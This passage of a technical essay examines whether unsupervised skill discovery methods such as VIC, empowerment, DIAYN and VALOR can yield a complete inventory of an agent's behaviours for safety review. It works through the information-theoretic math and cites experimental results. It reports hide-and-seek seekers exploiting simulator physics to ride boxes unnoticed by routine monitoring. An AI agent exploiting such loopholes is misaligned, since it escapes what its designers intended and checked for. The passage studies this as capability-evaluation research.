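# Unsupervised skill discovery as a way to list what an agent can do

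## What an inventory of an agent's behaviour would have to be

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Usually a designer gives the agent a task by defining a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Skill discovery has no set task and instead favours behaviours that an observer could tell apart, so a simulated robot may learn to run, hop and do flips without anyone asking for them. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), the paper that began this line of work, presented its method as a way to discover the options available to an agent. If that description holds, the result should also be an inventory of what the agent can do, including behaviour nobody planned.

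### Behaviour that nobody listed

Developers have a practical reason to want such a list. When a designer writes every training task, the tasks give a rough idea of what the agent will be able to do. They are a much poorer guide when a program generates them, or when agents set each other problems by competing.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Nothing in the reward concerned boxes or ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million after that, the hiders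 were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this was the last stage, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

Routine monitoring would probably have missed this. Baker and colleagues note that a team can learn a new skill without its reward changing, and box riding raised their running statistics on box movement only slightly. They also expected that watching the agents would become intractable as environments grew, so they proposed replacing it with a suite of tests for abilities they believed the agents might eventually learn, such as navigation, construction and keeping track of objects out of view. Researchers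 who thought ramp defence was the last strategy the agents would learn would be unlikely to have written a test for box riding.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, relied much more heavily on generated tasks. Their agent trained on about 700,000 games in XLand, a space of 3D worlds built by a program, while the system filtered out games that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that point. The researchers then placed it in a world that the generator could not have produced, with a target on an upper floor and no ramp leading there. The agent threw objects about, and after roughly five seconds a slab landed propped against the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether it was searching for a hidden ramp or just tended to move things around when stuck.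 A single episode that involved some luck is weak evidence of a dependable ability, but the researchers saw this behaviour only because somebody had written that test by hand.

More recent systems also automate the choice of tasks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games. In its self-improvement mode, the agent practises tasks that the language model Gemini proposes and scores.

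One answer is to generate the tests too. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried this with language models because new test suites still miss the "unknown unknowns" that their writers do not think to include. They had GPT-4o propose tasks for itself over 5,000 rounds and kept the 1,330 that differed enough from earlier ones, about 27 for every 100 rounds. At the end of the run, about 20 in every 100 proposals were still new, only a little below that average, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the procedure had probably not uncovered everything. Repeated runs produced similar collections, which shows that the method is stable but not that the collections are complete.

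Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give a general reason to expect trouble here. When a search process keeps producing new things, its eventual products are so far from its starting conditions that predicting them from those conditions may be intractable. They allow that such processes may have higher-level regularities that people could learn to predict, but leave this to further research.

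An agent's repertoire is the set of behaviours it can produce, whether or not anyone has seen them. An inventory is a written or stored list meant to represent that repertoire. Box riding was in the seekers' repertoire before any researcher saw it, but it was not yet in any inventory. An inventory can also list behaviours that the agent cannot produce.

### Terms, and a case with two rooms

*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), defines the standard terms, which are illustrated here with examples from XLand. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which in XLand means the positions, orientations and velocities of every object and player. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, for instance "walk towards the purple sphere if it is in view, otherwise keep turning". A trajectory is the sequence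 of states and actions produced by running a policy from a starting state until the episode ends, which in XLand takes 900 steps, or two minutes. The reward in XLand is 1 at each step where the player's goal holds and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy π to raise the expected sum of rewards, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

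To define a skill, we give the policy an extra input z, the skill code. The policy is then π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in state s under code z. In the usual procedure, as *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes it, the training program draws z at the start of an episode and holds it constant to the end. A skill is the policy that results from fixing z. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defined it this way, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still does. Some papers call the same thing an option. For example, suppose a robot starts in a doorway between room A and room B. If its network steers it towards A under code 1 and towards B under code 2, that single network has two skills.

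To say how different the two skills are, the field borrows two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

With two equally likely codes the entropy is 1 bit, with four it is 2 bits, and if the program always draws the same code it is 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, here the skill code and the visited state:

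I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once an observer has seen the state. The two forms are equal. By the first, the quantity is large when many codes are in use and an observer can tell from the state which one was running. By the second, it is large when the skills together reach many states but each one alone is predictable.

Suppose the program draws the two codes equally often, the observer sees only the room where the robot ends up, and each skill reaches its own room nine times in ten. An observer who finds the robot in A can be 90 per cent sure that code 1 was running. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, down from 1 bit at the start, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The effective number of skills is the number of fully distinct, equally used skills that would give the same mutual information,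 which here is 2^0.53 = 1.44. The table compares this case with three others.

| What the two skills do | Uncertainty left about the code (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Effective number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 always ends in A, code 2 always in B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each code reaches its own room 9 times in 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Code 1 always ends in A, code 2 in either room equally often | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.24 |
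| Both codes end in either room equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Papers differ in what they use to compute the last column. Eysenbach and colleagues compute an effective number from H(Z) alone. That figure measures how many skills the training program still draws for practice, and it can stay high even when the skills all do the same thing.

H(Z|S) is easy to work out by hand for two rooms, but nobody can compute it exactly for a simulated walking robot with about a hundred dimensions, because the calculation would have to cover every state and every skill. The common solution is to use a discriminator, a second network that takes a state s and outputs a probability q(z|s) for each skill code z. Using q in place of the true probabilities gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a poor discriminator makes the skills look less distinct than they are. In the nine-in-ten case, a discriminator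 that gives the likelier code a probability of 0.9 recovers the full 0.53 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 0.7 recovers only 0.36 bits.

The discriminator also provides a reward for training the policy, log q(z|s) − log p(z). This reward is intrinsic, meaning that it is computed from the agent's own behaviour and not from a task. With the accurate discriminator, the robot's reward is 0.85 bits for ending in the right room and −2.32 bits for ending in the wrong one, which averages to the same 0.53 bits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces skill discovery through this pairing of policy and discriminator.

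### Five requirements

A set of skills would have to meet five conditions to count as an inventory of an agent's behaviour.

1. Someone can execute every entry. An entry that people can run is an entry they can check. Gregor and colleagues draw the relevant line when they separate what is possible in an environment in theory from the options that an agent knows how to use.
2. No two entries duplicate each other, since repeats make a repertoire look larger than it is and waste the time of whoever inspects it.
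3. The list is complete. Without this, a behaviour's absence from the list is no evidence that the agent can't produce it, and that is the inference a safety reviewer would most like to draw.
4. A person can read what each entry does. "Code 17" warns nobody of anything. In the collection that Lu and colleagues built for language models, every family of tasks carries a name, a description and the ability it measures; a skill code arrives with none of these.
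5. The list describes the agent in question. A discovery run trains a policy of its own, and what that policy can do may differ from what the agent already in use can do, even in the same body and the same world.

Mutual information is most directly relevant to duplicates. Gregor and colleagues imagine three options, the first of which always leads to state 1 while the other two always lead to state 2, and they count these as two options. Drawing the first option half the time gives 1 bit of mutual information, or two effective skills, however the other half is divided. Drawing all three equally often gives 0.92 bits, or 1.89 effective skills, so the redundant option never raises the count and can slightly lower it. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because, as Eysenbach and colleagues concede, a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, even if a person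 wouldn't care about the difference. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) repeats the point eight years later.

The conditions also conflict. Whether a list is complete depends on how finely it divides behaviour. "Walks to room A" may be one entry, or a thousand if each route counts separately. Finer division leaves less out, but the list soon becomes too long for a person to read. Gregor and colleagues mention skill codes of n binary digits, which allow 2ⁿ skills. Twenty digits allow just over a million, and watching each skill once, at XLand's two minutes an episode, would take about four years without a break.

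A list of skills that is accurate for an agent while its weights are frozen can be out of date after another month of training. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that an assessment of a system that keeps generating new behaviour may stop holding, because the behaviour examined no longer represents what comes next.

### What skill discovery was for

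Most of this research aims to help agents learn later tasks, not to list what they can do. Eysenbach and colleagues say that the unsupervised stage should yield skills that make it easier to earn a task reward afterwards. Two papers from 2026, *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, describe much the same aim of learning behaviours without a reward and reusing them in later training. Eysenbach and colleagues come close to the idea of an inventory when they remark that skill discovery "partially answers" the question of which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment. But their experiments on later learning measure how much the skills help with training, not how much of the agent's possible behaviour they cover. In one experiment, they pick the skill that scores highest on a benchmark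 task, train it further on that task, and find that it learns faster than a policy starting from scratch. A set of fifty skills that misses nine tenths of what an agent can do will still speed up learning if one of the fifty starts close to the task. The claim that a skill set can serve as an inventory therefore needs its own evidence.

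## Counting options by the outcomes they reach: Variational Intrinsic Control

In 2016 Gregor and colleagues set out to build an algorithm that would "discover as many intrinsic options as it can". An option is a skill with a condition for stopping, and it is intrinsic if it meaningfully affects the world. They defined the full set of options as "the set of all things that are possible for an agent to achieve", regardless of the agent's goals. Earlier work had looked for a few options that help with a particular task. Gregor and colleagues argued that the much larger set is still manageable, because it needs only one entry per outcome and many action sequences lead to the same outcome.

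They also hoped to measure a method's success with a single number. Researchers can compare models of a dataset by the likelihood each gives to the data, but they had no common measure for agents that learn without a task. Gregor and colleagues proposed the mutual information between options and the states in which they end. Training maximises this quantity, which is also an estimate of how many things the agent can do.

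The list can include only options the agent has learned to use. This is reasonable if the list is for the agent. But for a safety reviewer, a missing entry may be something the agent cannot do or something this training run failed to learn.

### Empowerment

The idea of counting outcomes is about a decade older. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a paper from 2005, defined empowerment as the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between a sequence of n actions and what its sensors read afterwards:

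E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Here the agent is the sender, its sensors are the receiver, and the world is the channel between them. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the general rule that where nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps. That makes 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

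*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows how the maximisation removes duplicates. Suppose an agent in a corridor takes two steps, each left or right. It has four action sequences but only three end squares, because left-right and right-left both return it to the start. Each sequence gets a weight of one divided by the number of sequences that share its end square. The weights are 1, ½, ½ and 1, which add up to 3, the number of end squares. An agent that draws sequences in proportion to these weights reaches all three squares equally often and achieves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it drew the four sequences equally often, it would end at the start half the time and achieve only 1.5 bits.

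Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains, the "empty shell". The result can therefore be far larger than the repertoire of an agent whose controller is frozen.

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every action sequence. With five actions and 25 steps, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences. Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact value with a lower bound that neural networks could learn from images. In a small two-room world where they could still compute the exact values, the bound correlated almost perfectly with them, though the sequences were only five steps long.

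### Why fixed action sequences undercount

Nearly all of this work measured open-loop empowerment, in which the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the state along the way. A closed-loop agent looks at the state before each action. Salge and colleagues knew of an example in which feedback raised empowerment, but expected "little qualitative and quantitative difference for most scenarios".

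Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which the difference is large. A safe corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe moves on cells of one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Correct moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which colour it is on. Exact open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low and falls as the action sequences get longer, so an agent that tried to maximise it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks before each step can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can reach grows quadratically with the number of steps.

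"Variational Intrinsic Control" also compared the two kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The figures are effective numbers of reachable outcomes.

| Grid | Steps | Fixed sequences | Skills that react to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
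| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Trained networks produced both columns, so some of the gap may come from how well each version learned. But the chessboard result, which uses exact values for the fixed sequences, supports the same conclusion. A list of fixed action sequences would leave out most of what an agent can do in a noisy world, which is a good reason to list skills instead.

### The objective in two forms

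Write z for the skill code, s₀ for the state where the skill starts and s_f for the state where it stops. (Gregor and colleagues write Ω for z.) The first form of the objective is

I(z; s_f | s₀) = H(s_f | s₀) − H(s_f | z, s₀) = E[log p(s_f | s₀, z) − log p(s_f | s₀)]

where E is the average over many episodes. The trouble is the last term, p(s_f | s₀), the overall chance of ending in a given state. To get it, one would have to add up the chances under every skill.

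Bayes' rule gets around this, because the ratio inside the logarithm can be turned over:

p(s_f | s₀, z) / p(s_f | s₀) = p(z | s₀, s_f) / p(z | s₀)

which gives the second form:

I(z; s_f | s₀) = H(z | s₀) − H(z | s₀, s_f) = E[log p(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)]

The training program draws the skill codes itself, so it knows p(z | s₀). It doesn't know p(z | s₀, s_f), the probability that skill z was running given where the agent ended up. The discriminator q(z | s₀, s_f) estimates it, and the cost of using the estimate is

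I − E[log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)] = E[log p(z | s₀, s_f) − log q(z | s₀, s_f)] ≥ 0

The middle expression is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the distributions agree, so the version with q never exceeds the true mutual information and equals it when the discriminator is exact.

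The intrinsic reward for one episode is log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀), which Gregor and colleagues read as the logarithm of a count. Suppose the program draws N skills equally often and k of them end in the same state. Then p is 1/N, and the best possible discriminator gives each of those k skills a probability of 1/k, so the reward is log(N/k). With thirty skills that fall into ten groups of three, every skill earns log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and 2^3.32 is 10, the number of groups. The effective number of skills is 2 raised to the average reward in bits when the discriminator is exact.

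The groups can also be unequal, as in their example where option 1 leads to state 1 and options 2 and 3 both lead to state 2. The rewards, in bits, are these:

| How often the program draws options 1, 2 and 3 | Reward for option 1 | Reward for options 2 and 3 | Average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.918 | 1.89 |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, an observer who sees state 1 is sure of the option, so option 1 earns a reward of log₂ 1 − log₂ ⅓ = 1.58. An observer who sees state 2 can only guess between two options, so each of them earns log₂ ½ − log₂ ⅓ = 0.58. Because option 1 earns more than average, a program that adjusts its draws to the rewards will pick it more often, until it draws option 1 half the time and all the rewards are equal. The duplicate is still in the set, so although the count gives the right number of distinct options,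 someone who wants a list without repeats has to find and remove them.

The argument for treating learned skills as an inventory of what an agent can do is strongest when the environment has no randomness. If there are enough codes and training reaches the true maximum, the mutual information equals the logarithm of the number of reachable end states. That is possible only if the skills reach all of those states equally often, so the list is complete in the sense that each reachable end state has at least one skill that leads to it.

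### The algorithm, step by step

The first of the two algorithms in the paper uses explicit skill codes. One round of training goes as follows.

1. From state s₀, the program draws a code z from p(z | s₀).
2. The policy π(a | s, z) chooses actions, looking at the current state each time, until it chooses a special action that ends the skill. The agent is now in s_f.
3. The discriminator looks at s₀ and s_f and gives a probability to every code. The reward is log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀) for the code that was actually running.
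4. Any standard reinforcement-learning method uses this reward to update the policy.
5. The discriminator learns from the right answer, as an image classifier learns from a label.
6. The program makes z more likely in future draws from s₀ if its reward was above the running average there, and less likely if it was below.

The running average in step 6 is also an estimate of empowerment in s₀. Gregor and colleagues note that step 6 is optional and that p(z) can stay fixed. Eysenbach and colleagues later found that a learned p(z) tended to shrink to a handful of skills, and most work since then has kept p(z) fixed, including *IR-VIC* (2019), a method for finding useful sub-goals.

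The policy and the discriminator start untrained and improve together. If code 7 happens to end slightly to the left more often than the other codes do, the discriminator learns this pattern. The policy then earns more reward for going left when given code 7, and the difference grows.

### What the 2016 experiments counted

The first test was a small grid world with thirty codes, drawn equally often. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and after each step there was a 20 per cent chance that the environment pushed it in a random direction. In this test, skills ended at random rather than by the agent's choice, with a 5 per cent chance at every step, so they lasted about 20 steps on average. The reward was log 30 + log q, which is close to log 30 when the discriminator is confident and right, and very low when it is confident and wrong. After training, the skills had spread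 out, each going to its own small patch of the grid.

Thirty was also the most this agent could have scored, however many squares it could reach. In *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, Kwon (2020) objects that any method fixing the number of skills in advance has such a limit, and adds that a good number is hard to choose because it depends on unknown facts about the environment.

Gregor and colleagues reported other problems themselves. The algorithm worked with simple linear functions but failed with neural networks unless they fixed the reward while training the policy, then fixed the policy while training the reward. With continuous codes, only some runs succeeded. The algorithm also explored poorly. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not been trained on it and will probably predict the wrong code, so the agent earns a low reward for what may be a new option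 and learns to avoid that state.

The paper's second algorithm uses no separate codes. One network chooses the actions. A second network, which also sees the final observation, predicts which action the agent took at each step. The reward for a step is the logarithm of the second network's probability for that action minus the logarithm of the first network's. If the agent picks between two doors at random and the final observation reveals which door it took, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same place, the reward is zero. After training, the second network can serve as a set of skills, with the desired final observation as the code, so the number of skills isn't fixed in advance.

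This version scaled better. In a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms and no noise, trajectories of 25 steps reached an average empowerment of 6.0 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to e^6.0, or about 403, end states. The end points were spread roughly evenly over the reachable squares. In the same grid, noise in the form of random pushes reduced the count by nearly nine tenths, to the 45.9 in the table above. In a 3D world that the agent saw only as 40 × 40 pixel images, trajectories of 12 steps gave a count of 221 end states.

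In a 6 × 6 grid with three blocks to push, 15 steps gave about 1,200 states. The agent can stand on at most 36 squares, so most of that number comes from different arrangements of the blocks. During training, the agent first learned to go to different places and only later to move the blocks. Nobody told it that blocks were worth pushing, so this is the closest the paper comes to discovering unplanned behaviour. The paper doesn't say how many arrangements are reachable in 15 steps, so it is hard to judge how complete the result is.

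In one experiment, the correct number of outcomes is known. The agent saw two handwritten digits from MNIST and could raise or lower either digit by one, with 9 wrapping round to 0. After each action, the environment showed a randomly chosen image of the new digit. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and ten actions are enough to reach any of them. The agent's score was 4.6 nats, which corresponds to about 99.5 states. Gregor and colleagues also added two objects that moved randomly around a grid, and the agent's count stayed the same. So when the outcomes are few and well defined, the method can find nearly all of them and ignore what the agent doesn't control.

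Kwon later showed that the second algorithm's reward differs from the mutual information it is meant to maximise when the environment is random. In that algorithm an option is a whole trajectory, including the environment's random moves, and the reward leaves out the part of the mutual information that comes from those moves. Kwon argues that this leads training to worse solutions and proposes two corrections. The corrected quantity still has a drawback for an inventory. A whole trajectory always fixes its final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final states, including any entropy that comes from the environment. If the environment moved an agent at random to one of 100 squares, the agent would be counted as having 100 options even if it had no control over where it landed. In the digit experiment, the same formula would count which image happened to come up as well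 as which digit the agent chose.

### What the count leaves out

Two outcomes count as different only if their final observations differ. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent can push to their endless grid. The agent can still reach 61 squares in five steps. If it observes the box's position as well as its own, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, or about 221 combinations of positions. If it observes only its own position, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box, even though it moves the box just as much.

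Side effects are left off the list in the same way. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, classes the unseen box-pushing under "unperceivable actions", the uncertainty about the agent's actions that remains after the sensor reading. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects which parts of the future state count, so whoever sets the matrix also decides which side effects are invisible. Mohamed and Rezende use the whole image instead of choosing parts by hand, so any object in view counts, but a box behind a wall does not. Gregor and colleagues likewise computed their figures from final observations and left the full state of the environment to future work.

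The objective also excludes unreliable behaviour. Suppose the robot in the doorway between rooms A and B has one skill that always ends in A, another that always ends in B, and a third that ends in either room equally often. The mutual information is 1 bit if the program never draws the third skill, and drawing it more often lowers that value. Maximising the objective therefore removes the third skill, although a reviewer might well want to know that the robot sometimes ends up in the wrong room.

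The largest omission is the path the agent takes to an outcome. If the final observation records only position, a seeker that walks into a shelter and one that rides a box over the wall count as having the same skill, because they end in the same place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, another paper from 2005, give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These are the same action if one looks only at the page showing afterwards, but different actions if one also counts what the reader feels and sees along the way. They mention that a calculation could use the whole sequence of sensor readings instead of the last one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does something similar for a person working alongside a robot, measuring the person's influence over the whole trajectory and letting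 them react to what they see.

Counting paths would add box riding to the list, along with nearly everything else. The upper limit for T steps is T log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of actions. For five actions and 25 steps, that is 58 bits, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries, one for each action sequence. In the four-room grid without noise, almost every sequence traces its own path, so the list would grow from 403 end states to a size that no one could store or read.

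## Telling skills apart and predicting their effects: DIAYN, VALOR and DADS

A list of end states leaves out how the agent got there, and a list of every possible path is too long to store. Three methods from 2018 and 2019 fall between these extremes. They keep the skill code and the intrinsic reward of "Variational Intrinsic Control" (VIC) but change what the second network does. In DIAYN, this network takes every state of the episode as input, one at a time. In VALOR, it takes a sample of the changes over the whole episode, and in DADS, it predicts the next state from the current one. With these methods, skill discovery moved from grids to simulated robots and, in 2020, to a real one. The results are six to eight years old, but they clearly show what kind of list each method produces.

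### DIAYN: recognisable from any state

The method in "Diversity Is All You Need" is known as DIAYN. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the skill to determine which states the agent visits, and they wanted states rather than actions to give the skill away. Their example is a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it, so grip strength shouldn't count as a difference between skills. They also wanted each skill to act as randomly as it could while staying recognisable. With S for a visited state, A for an action and Z for the skill code, the objective is

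F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

I(S;Z) is large when a single state reveals the code. H(A|S) is large when the skills, taken together, act unpredictably. Subtracting I(A;Z|S) penalises skills that differ in their actions but not in the states they reach. Written out in entropies, H(A|S) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves three terms:

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

H(Z) is largest when the program draws all codes equally often, so Eysenbach and colleagues keep the codes' probabilities equal throughout training. Training optimizes the other two terms, the uncertainty about the code and the randomness of each skill's actions.

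DIAYN's training loop is much the same as VIC's, apart from the timing of the reward and the learning algorithm. DIAYN's discriminator predicts the skill z from every state s in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, so the agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z) at each step, while VIC gives one reward at the end of the skill. DIAYN updates the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that encourages random actions as well as high rewards, and gives the randomness a weight of 0.1.

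With 50 codes, the reward for a step is 0 when the discriminator assigns the correct code a probability of 1/50, the same as chance, and log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits when it assigns that code a probability of 1.

Although the term log p(z) is constant here, leaving it out would change what the agent learns, because log q(z|s) is never positive. The agent would receive a penalty at every step and would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. In the hopper benchmark, a simulated robot ends its episode by falling over, so the skills learned this way would probably be mostly ways of falling.

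Skills can share part of their route. In one experiment, the agent starts in a narrow hallway, where no discriminator could tell the skills apart, and learns to walk through it to a large room where the skills can separate. It learns this because the high rewards in the room outweigh the low rewards in the hallway.

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out what perfect training would produce on an N × N grid. With two skills, one optimal solution has one skill wander evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half. Every state then identifies the skill, giving the full 1 bit of information. Along the border, keeping the skills distinguishable conflicts with moving at random, because random moves would take the agent into the other half. Avoiding those moves leaves the solution within log 4/(2N) of the objective's upper bound, or 0.125 bits on an 8 × 8 grid. A shorter border reduces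 this loss, so in a world of two rooms joined by a door, the border falls at the door.

The ideal DIAYN list therefore divides the states into regions, one for each skill, with borders at natural bottlenecks. The list is complete in the sense that every state belongs to some entry, though "wanders about the top half" is a coarse description of what an agent can do. How far each skill spreads also depends on the randomness term, since two skills that stood still on different squares would be just as easy to tell apart. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave randomness little weight, a simulated point in a box learned skills that travelled far in different directions but missed large parts of the box. Increasing the weight made the skills cover more of the box, until they became hard to distinguish.

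### What the simulated bodies did

Eysenbach and colleagues tried DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies. The half cheetah and the hopper can move only within a vertical plane, while the ant can walk in any direction. With no task reward, the cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, dive, and hop in both directions. The ant learned to jump, rotate in place, flip onto its back and walk along many kinds of curve.

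The DIAYN paper also scored each skill with the benchmark's own reward. Hopper skills that hopped or stood for the whole episode scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained directly on that task reach 1,000 to 3,000. Skills that fell over at once scored under 100. On the cheetah, running in place, flopping onto its nose and doing backflips all scored −100, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. A person still had to watch the skills and name them, so DIAYN doesn't meet the requirement that each entry be readable.

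In a figure caption in an early version of the DIAYN paper, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that designers "cannot imagine some skills agents can acquire". If true, this would be a strong reason to use skill discovery to make the list. The cheetah skills are only weak evidence for it. Running forwards is what the benchmark rewards, running backwards is the same idea reversed, and flips and falls are easy to imagine for anything with legs. A designer might well not foresee that this particular body, with these motors in this simulator, can complete a flip, but nobody asked designers to record their expectations before training, so there is nothing to compare the skills with. The box riding in hide-and-seek is better evidence, because the researchers there had thought the agents were done finding new strategies. In another version of the DIAYN caption, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote more modestly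 that it is challenging to craft reward functions that elicit these behaviours. This is easier to accept, since someone who can picture a backflip still has to express it as a numerical reward.

DIAYN's list of skills for the ant is incomplete. Most of the skills move the ant in arcs, and none makes it walk in a straight line. None scored above 1,000 on the ant benchmark, which is roughly what an ant gets for doing nothing, whereas algorithms trained on the task score between 700 and 2,000. The ant's body can evidently run straight ahead, which is the behaviour the benchmark is meant to test, but someone who took the list to be complete would wrongly conclude that it can't.

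Eysenbach and colleagues also trained 50 skills on each of two older control problems, and many of these skills were variants of the same behaviour. In the inverted pendulum, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The successful skills kept the cart at different points along the track or rocked it back and forth at different speeds and distances. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Most successful skills reversed first to gather speed, but others started forwards, rolled back and then turned round for the climb. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

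DIAYN rewards two skills for balancing the pole in slightly different places as much as it rewards them when one balances the pole and the other drops it. Its list of skills therefore only partly meets the requirement that no two entries duplicate each other.

### Why the draw of codes stays fixed

Drawing every code with equal probability keeps more skills in use. When Eysenbach and colleagues instead let the program learn p(z), as VIC allows, the effective number of skills, computed from H(Z), fell by a factor of ten. They call this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that whoever has will be given more. They set p(z) proportional to e^ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to the right code. If the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1 for one skill and 0.1 for another, the program draws the first skill ten times as often. The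 second then gets little practice, so it stays hard to recognise and is drawn even less often.

In VIC's example with three options, the same kind of adjustment was useful because it corrected the count for a duplicate. During training, however, the program can't distinguish a duplicate from a skill that hasn't developed yet, so it trains both less. Drawing skills from a fixed distribution keeps the undeveloped skills in training, but it also keeps the duplicates.

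The tenfold difference shows that learning p(z) leaves most codes out of training. It doesn't show that DIAYN found 50 distinct behaviours, because the measure counts codes in use.

A reviewer who watched each skill separately would not see everything the trained network can do, because skills can also be combined in sequence. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy that chose a new code every 10 steps, and the cheetah learned to jump over a row of hurdles. With a new code every 100 steps, the ant could navigate a series of waypoints.

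### VALOR: changes over a whole episode

A discriminator that sees one state at a time has no information about order. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, point out that it may fail to separate behaviours that pass through the same states in a different sequence. Their method, Variational Autoencoding Learning of Options by Reinforcement, or VALOR, infers the code from the trajectory τ as a whole. It maximises

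E[log q(z|τ)] + β H(π|z)

where H(π|z) is the randomness of the policy's actions summed over the episode and β is a small weight, 0.001 in their experiments. VIC and DIAYN are both special cases of this formula. If q looks only at the final state and β is 0, the result is VIC with a fixed draw of codes. If log q(z|τ) is the sum of log q(z|s) over all the states in the episode, the result is DIAYN.

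A round of training collects 1,000 episodes, each with a randomly drawn code. The program then uses these episodes to make recognisable behaviour more likely and to train the discriminator, with the codes as labels.

VALOR withholds the agent's actions from its discriminator, because the agent could otherwise use them to signal the code while ignoring its environment. The discriminator works from 11 evenly spaced observations, or about one every 25 steps in training episodes of 250 steps. Achiam and colleagues chose this spacing partly for speed and partly because they weren't interested in rapid jitter. The discriminator receives only the differences between neighbouring observations. These are all zero when the agent stands still, whatever its pose, so the agent gets no more reward for standing still in fifty different poses than in one.

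The table shows how many bits each kind of discriminator could learn about which of two equally likely codes was running. The DIAYN figures are averages over the states of the episode.

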